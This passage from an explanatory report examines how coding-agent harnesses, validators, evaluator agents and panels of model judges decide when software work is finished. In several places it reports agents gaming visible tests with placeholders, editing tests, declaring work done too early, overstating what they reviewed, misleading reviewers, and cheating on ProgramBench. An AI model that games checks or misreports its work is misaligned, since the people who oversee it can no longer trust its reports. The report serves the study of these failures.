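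The trade-off is also an observation about current methods rather than a proven limit. The paper cites Rice's theorem in support, but the theorem doesn't limit how efficient or how hard to fool a usually reliable judge could be. The Qwen Team's own results on bug fixes suggest that developers can improve robustness substantially without giving up tests.

Feedback from real users may come closest to having all three properties, because it comes from the people whose intentions matter and a popular coding agent gets a lot of it. When the Qwen Team trained a model on signals from users' conversations and behaviour, the model's score on one private benchmark rose by 13.3 percentage points. But users react only to what they notice. The secretary would complain about a confusing email, but she would never see the copied rule in the code. A model trained on her reactions might learn to make apps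 that please people in the first week but have flaws they can't see.

To judge large programs built from a specification, the Qwen Team used an agent that inspected the code and assessed it over several rounds. Training on work the agent selected gave better results than training on the same amount of randomly chosen work. Random selection is fairly easy to beat, but the result shows that an imperfect judge can provide some useful guidance on tasks that no set of tests covers.

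### Learning taste from examples and feedback

A model could still learn to judge software well. People learn taste without a formal definition of it. A junior designer looks at good work, tries to produce some, hears what is wrong with it and gradually starts to notice the same faults unprompted. Models are trained on far more software than any designer has seen, and training can give them more feedback than any junior designer receives.

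Agents have improved quickly at work that people judge. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, including web apps, animation and architecture, and human evaluators compare the results with a professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of the projects when the index first appeared. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, nearly twice the score of Opus 4.8. Better harnesses contributed to the increase. In January, The Washington Post (2026) had described a browser game that an agent made for the index. The game was playable but lacked the brewing theme the client had requested.

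On Epoch AI's tasks, the top score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, though the two rounds may not be exactly comparable. METR also saw signs of progress in code quality. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and the step to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved quality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model has better visual judgement when it builds websites, games and apps. This is OpenAI's description of its own product, but it is consistent with the other results.

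Developers can also automate some judgements about code. Verraes describes a process in which one agent writes code that works and ordinary analysis tools then flag possible faults, such as duplicated code. A second agent decides whether each fault is worth fixing, and a third makes the repairs one at a time. Participants at the retreat seemed to think this worked well, provided that thorough tests could confirm that each repair didn't change the program's behaviour. Such an analysis tool could well find the copied rule in the cancellation feature. Verraes thinks people still need to make the larger design decisions.

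Most of these scores measure how well models produce good work, not how well they recognise it. A model could learn to write better first drafts and still be unable to tell which of them need revision. *Aletheia* refers to well-documented inconsistencies between models' ability to generate answers and their ability to verify them. Hong's finding that models prefer their own output is another reason to distinguish the two abilities. Models also remain weak at learning from examples during a single job, according to Hong and colleagues, so an agent may not pick up a client's taste just from seeing work the client likes.

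A more direct test would be to ask an agent, before it submits each product, how likely the client is to accept it, and then compare its estimates with the clients' decisions. If clients accepted about 80% of the products it rated at 80%, and about 30% of those it rated at 30%, its judgement would be useful for deciding when to stop, even if many of the products were poor.

For some work, agents may not need much judgement. Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task from its October evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that task. Stopping after the first draft does little harm when that draft is nearly always good enough and a person can see at a glance when it isn't.

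## Harnesses that give the agent an outside standard of completion

Because agents often misjudge when their work is done, a developer may want to take part of that decision away from them. The harness can keep a run from ending, or it can check the work against a standard that someone set beforehand. The first method only makes the agent keep working, while the second can also show it what is missing. Many harnesses do both, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

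### Loops, stop hooks and goal conditions

The simplest harness of this kind is a loop that restarts the agent whenever it stops. Huntley's one-line version, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, sends Claude Code the same file of instructions each time a run ends, indefinitely. Each run starts with an empty context window, so the agent has to work out where it left off from files on disk, mainly the specifications and a prioritised to-do list. Huntley used the loop to build a new programming language and its compiler, and told the agent to do only the most important item in each run and then update the list.

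Huntley's loop cannot detect when a product is finished. When the list runs out, he has the agent compare the code with the specifications and write a new one. He also throws the list away when the work goes off course, and calls this stage "a matter of taste". A person therefore decides when to stop. The loop can still help on large jobs, where agents tend to stop while they could still make progress. On a small bug fix, it would keep every run going after the fix was finished.

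A stop hook adds a condition for ending the run. It is a command that the harness runs automatically each time the agent finishes responding. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code the hook can be a script. If the script exits with code 2, the harness sends the agent back to work with the script's error message as feedback. A developer working for the club could write a script that makes two overlapping bookings and exits with code 2 if the app accepts both. The agent would then have to keep working until the app refused the second booking.

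If such a script crashes with any other error code, Claude Code lets the run end, so a broken check doesn't keep the agent working. The hook also runs when the agent stops to ask a question, and may send it back to work without an answer. A check that can never pass could keep the agent running indefinitely, so Claude Code passes the script a flag that the developer can use to let the run end.

The agent might also pass a check by editing the test. For bug fixes, Anthropic recommends writing a test that fails because of the bug, saving it, and using another hook to prevent the agent from changing it. Anthropic says that passing this test proves the bug is gone, but it proves this only for the cases the test covers.

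A goal condition replaces the script with a written instruction. The user types "/goal" and a condition of up to 4,000 characters, such as "all tests in this folder pass". According to Anthropic, after each turn the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible to meet. If the condition is not yet met, the agent starts another turn with the model's reason as guidance. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example of raising a home page's score on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages, to at least 90 within five tries.

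The small model cannot run commands or open files, so it judges only what has appeared in the conversation. That is enough for test results, because the agent runs the tests and their output appears there. It is less reliable for a condition such as "the agent has reviewed every file", because the model might accept the agent's claim, and agents often overstate how much they have reviewed. Anthropic advises users to specify a measurable end state and a check that would demonstrate it. Developers can also use an experimental type of hook that lets the judging model open files and run commands.

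Agentic Software Engineering ranks these methods by how strictly they control when the agent stops, from a check requested in the prompt, through a goal condition, to a stop hook that runs a script. But even the strictest method enforces only what someone wrote down. If the club's developer forgets to include a check for the cancellation email, the script will pass even if that feature is missing.

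### A feature list written before the work

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes an attempt to have the model itself write the standard of completion. Anthropic had found that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop over many context windows, could not build a production-quality web app from a request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that several features already worked and declare the whole job done. Restarting the agent in a loop can't fix this second failure, because it may reach the same conclusion from the same code each time.

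Anthropic's harness begins with a session that expands the user's request into a file of features before any are built. Each feature has a description and steps for testing it. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 entries. To test the button that starts a new chat, for example, the tester clicks it and confirms that a new conversation opens with a welcome screen and appears in the sidebar. Every entry starts marked as failing.

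Each later session reads the list and progress notes, picks one unfinished feature, builds it and tests it. The agent may change only the field that records whether the feature passes, and its prompt includes a strongly worded instruction not to delete or rewrite tests. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to improperly change JSON than an ordinary text document.

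The list makes missing work visible. If it includes "cancelling a booking emails the member", that entry stays marked as failing until a session deals with it. In the formula C = s × q, the list is meant to raise s, the share of required behaviour that the agent attempts.

An agent can still mark an entry as passing too soon. Anthropic found that Claude tended to do this after running a few tests or sending requests to the server, without noticing that the feature didn't work for a user. Giving the agent a browser and telling it to test each feature as a person would greatly improved the results. Some bugs remained because the agent couldn't see everything in the browser. For example, its browser tool did not show the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them had more bugs.

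Anthropic published no scores and no comparison with an agent that lacked the list, so the evidence is the company's own experience with web apps. Nothing established that the 200 features were the right ones, either. A clone of a well-known product is a fairly easy case, since the model's training already covers roughly what it should contain. Anthropic later wrote that this harness had required a detailed specification from the user, and the company built another harness in which an agent writes the specification.

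A newer model can also make part of a harness unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company used to clear the context window partway through a job because Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish early as it approached its context limit. Anthropic dropped this step for Opus 4.5, which it says had largely stopped finishing early, although Greenblatt suspected that Opus 4.5 still did so on his tasks.

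### Why a visible check becomes the target

An agent that can see the checks it must pass before it may stop tends to work on passing them, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. A failing check is often the most specific instruction the agent has, because it gives an input, the expected result and the actual result. But the smallest edit that makes the check pass may do much less than the requirement calls for. If the check for the cancellation email tests whether the words "Email sent" appear on the screen, the agent can display those words without connecting the app to an email service.

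Huntley saw many such placeholders and added an instruction in capital letters against them, but the agent sometimes ignored it. He attributes the placeholders to training that rewarded the models for code that compiles, since a placeholder compiles as well as a full implementation.

The resulting score can be very misleading. Suppose a program should have 10,000 behaviours and gets 60% of them right. A check of 500 chosen at random will find about 200 failures. If the agent repairs just those 200, its score on the check rises from 60% to 100%, but the program improves only from 60% to 62%. The agent would then stop with 3,800 behaviours still wrong. The AgentSWE products that did well on visible examples and badly on hidden cases had a similar gap.

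The problem is smaller when the check covers nearly everything that matters. An agent that works only to pass an exhaustive test of the overlap rule will produce a correct overlap rule. For larger programs, where the check can cover only a sample of cases, the harness can hide those cases and report only which parts of the program are weak. The agent then has to investigate those parts itself, and is more likely to repair neighbouring cases too.

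### Factory's experiment

Factory, a company that sells a coding agent called Droid, built a harness on this principle and tested it on ProgramBench, where the agent must recreate a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot read. Luan (2026), in *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks*, compared the harness with a single agent on 24 tasks, using Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The single agent built the program, checked its own work and decided when to stop. The harness divided the work among three roles, all filled by the same model at the same reasoning level.

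A validator first explored the original program and wrote a set of test cases, weighted by importance, with rules for deciding whether the copy's output matched. An implementer then built the copy. The validator ran its cases on each version and grouped the failures by cause. An orchestrator discarded the findings it thought were mistaken, told the implementer what to work on next, and decided when to submit. No person intervened in either condition, and neither the single agents nor the three roles could see the benchmark's hidden tests.

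On gdal, a tool for processing maps and satellite images, the validator wrote hundreds of test cases. For each one, it ran the original and the copy in identical folders, then compared their exit codes, normal output, error messages and every file they created, changed or deleted. These had to match byte for byte. The validator allowed only two exceptions, a memory address in debugging output and a date in a file header, and recorded evidence that the original's output varied in both places.

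Luan describes the separation between the roles as a wall. The implementer never saw the cases or their raw results. The orchestrator might tell it that all eleven methods of producing a grid were missing, or that the commands for contours and hill shading needed work. The implementer then ran the original program to find out how those features should behave, so it didn't need the cases to learn what was correct. The validator could add cases as it learned more but could not relax them to suit what the implementer had built.

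With Fable 5 as a single agent, Droid wrote 17,000 lines of code for gdal and passed 36% of the hidden tests. With the system, it wrote 115,000 lines and passed 90%. The table gives each model's median scores on only the tasks where both versions received a full score.

| Model | Tasks | Single agent | System | Single agent's typical time | System's typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 24 | 56.7% | 89.3% | 8.5 hours | 96 hours |
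| Kimi K3 | 20 | 45.1% | 75.4% | 9 hours | 64 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 | 48.6% | 66.2% | 1.5 hours | 24 hours |

The system scored higher in 62 of these 65 comparisons. All three declines were with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores fell from 43% to 21% on its copy of the log viewer lnav, from 62% to 57% on tree-sitter (which parses source code), and by less than half a point on the database DuckDB. The table omits a fourth decline, with Kimi K3 on the code checker cppcheck, because the single agent's evaluation timed out. The single agent's copy had already passed 12% of the tests by then, while the system's copy passed only 4%.

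### Was it the standard or the spending?

Luan ran each combination of task, model and method only once, so luck could have affected any single score, and the headline results probably exaggerate the gain. On gdal, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 57% and 58.5% of the tests working alone, while Fable 5 passed 36%, even though it had the highest median overall. On the file archiver 7-Zip, Luan reports a rise from 54% to 95% with Fable 5, but the other two models passed 76% and 78% alone. Compared with the best single agent, the system's gain is 32 points on gdal instead of 54, and 17 points on 7-Zip instead of about 40. Luck affects the medians less, and it is unlikely to explain an improvement in 62 of 65 comparisons.

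Luan also picked the tasks by hand, mostly from those with the lowest public scores, and dropped some hard candidates for reasons including that safety filters repeatedly blocked the work or that a single agent already did well. This selection makes the system look more useful than it would be on the whole benchmark, because the best public scores on the other 176 tasks had a median of 89%, which leaves much less room for improvement. On six of the Fable 5 tasks, Fable's safeguards blocked the work, so an Opus model did it instead.

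Factory plans to build the method into one of its products, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It did publish the scores from every completed evaluation, including scores that got worse, and they came from the benchmark's own tests. But nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the experiment.

The most serious weakness of the comparison is the difference in spending. On gdal, the system used 14 times as many credits as the single agent and ran for 197 hours instead of 15. Almost any method might look good with that advantage. Luan replies that budget did not cause the difference in results, because the single agent ended its own run every time, and a larger budget changes nothing for an agent that has chosen to stop. On this account, the outside standard changed the judgement of completion, and the extra spending followed. The cost breakdown of the gdal run fits this,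 since the implementer accounted for 97% of the system's cost and the validator for only 2%, so nearly all the extra money went on building.

A larger budget alone would not have helped, as the reply says, but that does not show that the agent needed an outside standard, because a restart loop can also make an agent spend more. In Anthropic's test on a different selection of tasks, giving Opus 5 five sessions raised its score by ten points without a validator or hidden cases. An agent that kept restarting until it had spent as much as Factory's system might have achieved much of the same improvement, or it might have looked at its copy each time and declared the job done.

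A matched comparison would restart one group of agents in this position and tell them to keep comparing the copy with the original until they had spent as much as the system. A second group would use the validator's standard but be able to see its cases, which would show whether hiding them matters. Each group would need several runs per task, on randomly chosen tasks. Researchers could also save the copies at regular intervals and score them later, to compare the methods at any level of spending. If restarted agents reached 85% on gdal, the standard would have added little beyond persistence, but if they stalled at 50%, Luan's explanation would look much stronger.

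### A written specification without enforcement

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is a more modest academic experiment covering all 200 ProgramBench tasks. One agent explored the original program and wrote a specification under six headings, such as options, error patterns and edge cases. A second agent, starting with an empty context window, built the copy from that specification and could still run the original if anything was unclear. The comparison agents used the same harness but went straight to building.

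| Model | Tests passed without specification | Tests passed with specification | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | 130% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 56% |

All four gains were statistically significant. With GPT-5.5, the specification improved 150 programs and made 38 worse. The share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 1.5% to 6.5%.

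A written specification that the agent consults as it builds gives it another chance to notice requirements it has overlooked. GPT-5.5 worked without one when it built a copy of gomplate, a tool for filling in text templates whose functions come in many groups. It listed all the groups on its fourth turn but never mentioned six of them in its remaining 25 turns. Its copy left out all six, which caused 126 tests to fail. The six groups were dormant requirements in Simon's sense.

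As in Factory's experiment, the comparison agents all stopped by choice, after a median of 22 to 177 turns, depending on the model, out of a possible 1,000. Chen, Chang and colleagues also conclude that a larger budget would not have helped these agents, but again nobody tested this by making them continue. The paper's cost figures are somewhat better evidence that the standard itself matters. Most of the extra money went on finding out what to build. When it had the specification, GPT-5.5 spent only 6% more on building, and GPT-5.4 mini spent 17% less, yet both built better programs.

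The gains were still far smaller than Factory's. On the 29 hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 improved from 30.8% to 40.0%, while the medians in Factory's experiment rose by 18 to 33 points. The tasks, models and budgets all differ, so no single cause can explain the gap. One likely cause is that SpecFirst never checked the copy against the specification or sent the builder back to work. In 52% of a sample of 50 failed tests, the specification described the behaviour correctly but the builder implemented it wrongly or only in part. A validator that kept testing the copy could have caught many of these failures.

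In the same sample, the specification was imprecise in 26% of cases, left out the behaviour in 10% and described it wrongly in 4%. The remaining cases came from the test environment. The agent writing the specification had to decide for itself when the specification was complete, with no oracle to confirm it. With GPT-5.5, that agent's exploration ran only 58% of the lines in the original programs on average, compared with 55% for an agent that went straight to building. Writing the specification first therefore moved part of the decision about when to stop to an earlier stage, where an agent can also stop too soon.

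### A compiler with ready-made tests

For a few kinds of software, other people have already written a thorough standard. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 project at Anthropic to build one of these, a compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. C compilers have large public test suites, and a new compiler's results can be checked against those of GCC, a well-established one. Carlini ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in loops that kept restarting them, with instructions to continue until the compiler was perfect. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

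Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the other feedback the agents received. He writes that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. He collected test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs, and added checks whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. When new features kept breaking old ones, he set up automatic tests that blocked such changes. Left alone, Claude would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them.

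The tests also had to give each agent something it could work on. With hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could take a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel failed, the bug was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and different agents could search different files.

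These checks showed that much of the compiler worked. It passed 99% of most test suites, built a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, and compiled the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, among other programs. Carlini had not expected an agent to manage this so soon. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

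The compiler was still poor in other ways. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced slower code than GCC did with all of them off. Its source code was reasonable but well below an expert's standard. The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. On one type of processor, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit within 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that step.

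Missing checks explain only part of this. Speed is easy to measure, and Carlini had assigned one agent to improve the compiled code and another to critique the design. He also tried hard to fix several of the remaining faults himself, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that worked. The model had nearly reached the limit of its ability. Still, the 99% pass rate didn't reflect the slow code or the mediocre design, and an agent that stopped when the test suites passed would have had little left to do. Carlini warns that when an autonomous agent's code passes its tests, people can easily assume the work is done, though it seldom is.

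### Who supplies the target

A harness can use an outside standard to enforce part of what "finished" means, but only if a source for that standard exists. Factory's validator could write hundreds of strict cases because it had a working program to copy, and Carlini's agents had test suites that others had built over many years. Luan acknowledges that most work has no such source, and suggests that a standard for a new product might come from designs and sequences of steps that the user has approved. In *Loop engineering*, Anthropic likewise recommends goal conditions for users who know what "done" looks like.

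The club knows only part of this. An agent could turn the club's paragraph into a list of about forty features and show it to the secretary before writing any code. She might cross out the waiting list, notice that nothing covers weekly bookings, and add them. This would take her a few minutes, and gaps are easier to spot in a page of plain sentences than in a finished app. A harness could then keep the agent working until every item passed, and a separate validator could test the items without showing the agent its test cases.

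The list would not specify how good each feature has to be. The item "The secretary can cancel a booking" passes with or without a confirmation box. The secretary could add an item that requires a confirmation box, but she may not know she wants one until she has cancelled the wrong booking.

Mistakes in the standard can also do harm, because the harness enforces them as firmly as the correct parts. Huntley's specification for his programming language gave one keyword two conflicting meanings. The agent worked from it for a month and wasted a lot of time before Huntley noticed that the fault was in the specification.

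## Whether a second agent or a panel of models judges better

A second model could judge what a written standard leaves out, because it can look at the finished product and report what is missing or poor. A developer can also use an ensemble, which combines the results from several models or from several runs of one model.

### Producing a good answer and recognising it

An ensemble can produce more candidates, so that at least one is likely to be good, or it can judge a candidate that already exists. Dahal and colleagues separate the two with a simple formula:

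P(correct submission) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the system submits it, given that it exists)

The chance of getting a correct app is coverage, the chance that at least one version is right, multiplied by selection, the chance that a judge then picks a right one. Suppose five agents each build a club's app. If coverage is 60% and selection is 80%, the club gets a correct app 48% of the time. Adding agents can raise only coverage, and improving the judge can raise only selection.

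Choosing among candidates is also easier than deciding when to stop, as the WebDevJudge comparisons suggested. A judge that picks the best of five apps may not notice that all five lack the cancellation email.

Dahal and colleagues measured judgement on proofs and puzzles, where they could mark every answer right or wrong. Each worker rated its confidence in its own answer, and the controller gave a verdict on the answers it reviewed. The researchers then calculated how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one, which would happen half the time by guessing. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on competition-style proofs, the correct answer ranked higher 55% of the time using the workers' confidence and 88% of the time using the controller's verdicts.

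The same model filled both roles, so model strength does not explain why the controller judged better. The controller had its own instructions, started from finished work, and could assign another worker to check an argument. Its advantage was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and almost disappeared for GPT-5.5 on one set of puzzles. These results agree with the bug-fix experiments, where a fresh instance of a model judged patches better than the agent that wrote them.

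### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic has built a separate judge into a harness that builds whole web apps. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran reports that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

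Rajasekaran began with the appearance of web pages, and wrote four criteria to make taste easier to grade. Design quality meant that colours, type and layout formed a coherent whole. For originality, a page needed deliberate choices, and lost marks for templates and familiar signs of AI generation such as purple gradients over white cards. Craft covered technical matters such as spacing and contrast, and functionality meant that people could find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing. He emphasised design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two.

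The evaluator learned his preferences from examples with detailed scores. It opened each page in a browser, took screenshots, graded the page and wrote a critique. The generator then revised the page or started again in another style. A page went through 5 to 15 rounds, which could take four hours.

Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A harness that always submits the latest version would therefore sometimes submit a worse page. Submitting the highest-scoring version would solve this only if the evaluator's scores matched his preferences.

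Some of the improvement came from the criteria alone. The generator could read them too, and its first drafts were better than pages made without them, before the evaluator had given any feedback. A phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" also had the side effect of making the designs look more alike.

For complete apps, Rajasekaran added a planner to expand a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. He instructed it to plan ambitious features but avoid technical detail, because a mistake there would spread through everything built later. The generator worked in sprints, one feature at a time. Before each sprint, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on a "sprint contract". One contract for a game-making app had 27 criteria. The evaluator then used the app in a browser and graded its product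 depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The sprint failed if any grade fell below a set threshold.

A sprint contract resembles a Scrum team's definition of done, except that two models negotiate it and no one represents the client.

| Product | Model | Set-up | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker | Opus 4.5 | Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Game maker | Opus 4.5 | Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 |
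| Music software | Opus 4.6 | The same three roles, without sprints | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The single agent's game maker looked plausible, but the game characters did not respond to input. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although a wall too high to jump blocked his way. The harness's evaluator had caught faults that a glance at the screen would miss, such as a rectangle-fill tool that placed tiles only where the drag began and ended.

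The result doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed to the difference. The planner had turned one sentence into 16 features, so the harness was attempting a larger product, and it spent 22 times as much as the single agent. Rajasekaran describes a few builds that he judged himself, and reports no repeated runs and no single-agent run that also spent $200.

Rajasekaran's account of the evaluator's faults is probably more informative than the comparison. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then concluded that they did not matter and approved the work. In the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, his colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe the same habit of finding bugs and deferring them. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and changed its instructions. This took several rounds, and the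 evaluator still missed bugs in parts of the app it had not explored thoroughly.

So the evaluator worked partly because an engineer had spent time teaching it his own standard. A client who adds a second agent without teaching it a standard may get a lenient evaluator. Greenblatt's reviewers had a related weakness, since the agents they reviewed could mislead them.

With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator inspect the app only after the generator had finished building it. He concluded that the evaluator had become unnecessary overhead on work the model could do reliably alone, but still helped with work at the edge of the model's ability.

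The music software was at that edge. The generator handed it over after about two hours and $71. The evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls, though the specification called for both. After another hour of building, the evaluator found that the record button changed state when clicked but recorded nothing. It had now caught the generator stopping early twice on this build. All three inspections together cost about $10, while the generator's work after its first handover cost about $43.

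However, the evaluator could not hear, so it could confirm that the app had set a tempo and added a melody, but not that anyone would want to listen to the result. Prabaker and Wilson report that people found the app well developed but its music poor.

### Cursor's judge and its browser

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used a judge in a much larger experiment. Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a single agent building a browser engine often stopped and announced success when it was far from finished. Lin then tried several agents with equal status, but they avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

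Lin's next design, described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), divided the work among a planner, a lead agent and many workers. When the lead agent finished, an independent judge decided whether the work was complete or the system should run again. Lin credits this separation of roles with solving most of the coordination problems, but he gives no figures for how often the judge was right.

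Lin later removed the judge to keep the system simple, because the agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The lead agent then began to claim too early that the work was finished, among other faults. Lin had also removed the separate planner, and he blames these faults on the lead agent having too many jobs at once, so they may not show that the judge had been useful.

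His final design had no judge either. Planners only planned, and they kept receiving workers' reports after they had judged their work finished, so new information could restart them. The January report presents the browser as a test of the system with the judge, but the later report seems to attribute the main week-long run to the final design, so it is unclear whether a judge ever approved the browser that Cursor published.

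That browser had more than a million lines of code, but at first other people could not run it. Two days after the announcement, the critic embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that it failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly.

Three days later, the project had build instructions and the browser ran. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, found Google's home page and his own site legible and mostly correct, with obvious glitches such as a huge plus icon near the search button. In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) learned that an agent had switched off JavaScript, which most modern sites need, while other agents were still building that part of the browser. The pages Lin demonstrated were usable but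 slow.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) also rated the code poorly for maintainability, at 1.3 out of 5, which placed it in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees. The firm used its own commercial tool, but the score is consistent with Lin's remark that the first version's architecture was unfit to grow into a full browser.

The failed builds were partly a choice. When Lin required every saved version to be correct, one small mistake could halt the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote one another's work. He instead accepted a steady rate of small errors, and suggests a final repair pass before any release. Cursor never meant the browser to be a product, but a judge that checked only whether the program compiled would have rejected all 100 of those versions, so Cursor had no such check on what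 it published.

Lin attributes other shortcomings to his instructions. Agents told to implement the web's published standards spent effort on features that few sites use, and they neglected speed until he asked for it. A judge working from the same instructions would have had little reason to object to either.

In response to the project, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single Codex agent and produced a basic browser in 20,000 lines. Willison found that the browser displayed his site well apart from a missing image (*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, 2026). The two projects had different aims, but the skilled person who steered this one throughout may have been a better judge of what to do next than anything in Cursor's system.

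### The arithmetic of a majority vote

If one judge is unreliable, a panel might do better. Suppose three judges each have a 70% chance of giving the right verdict on the club's app, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges the figure is about 90%, and a large enough panel would almost never be wrong. This result is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Voting has the opposite effect when judges are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, so a panel of lenient judges can be more lenient than any one of them.

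The theorem also requires independent errors. Score a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let σ² be the variance of one judge's score. The average score of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. If each pair of judges has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller number of independent judges gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

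With ρ = 0.5, nine judges count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent votes. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The formula describes how much the average verdict varies, so it only roughly predicts how often a majority is right, which depends on how the errors coincide. For example, if nine judges all give one shared verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, and each is right 70% of the time in both cases, the correlation is 0.5. The majority is then right about 80% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of three independent judges would be.

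### Judges that make the same mistakes

Measured correlations between models are close to those in the example. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

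The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. With the same individual error rates, the panel would have reached about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to accurate judges barely helped, and the first five judges supplied 90% of the panel's effective votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

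These models are now old, and comparing sentences is much simpler than judging an app. But better models might not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models were more correlated. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgments.

An average correlation can also hide how often every model is wrong on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of such cases β. A system that picks one of its models' answers, by vote or any other method, cannot be right more than 1 − β of the time. Across 67 models, β was 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems and 7.9% on coding tasks. The mathematics figure rests on only 17 problems, but it is more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations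 between pairs of models.

Chen also found that on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the single best one unless something in the question showed which model to trust. The gains came from combining models that failed on different questions, and adding more models did little. For the club, one reviewer that makes unusual mistakes could help more than six that all overlook the cancellation email.

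Models can share preferences as well as errors. A panel of models from several companies might dilute the preference for their own output that Epoch AI observed, because each model would favour different work. It would not help with the tendency Rajasekaran noticed in his evaluator to judge anything written by a language model generously, because votes from other models with the same tendency would only reinforce it.

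### Nine judges on a question of fact

ProgramBench shows that models can often disagree even on a narrow question. In the side experiment with internet access, Yang and colleagues had nine judges from three model families inspect the record of each run to decide whether the agent had looked up the original source code or submitted a wrapper around the original program. The researchers flagged a run if most judges found a violation. For the three stronger models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks, and Yang and colleagues concluded that violations were still hard to detect reliably.

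A panel can disagree often and still reach a reliable verdict. Nine judges who were each right 92% of the time, with independent errors, would split on 53% of tasks, yet their majority would almost never be wrong. But models' errors tend to coincide, which makes disagreement rarer for judges of a given accuracy. The real judges were therefore probably less accurate than 92%, if disagreement here means any split vote. How far to trust the majority depends on how close the votes were.

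These judges had a complete record and a fairly clear definition of cheating. A panel asked whether an app is finished has neither a complete account of what the client wants nor an agreed threshold for "good enough", so it would probably do worse.

### Several agents against one at equal cost

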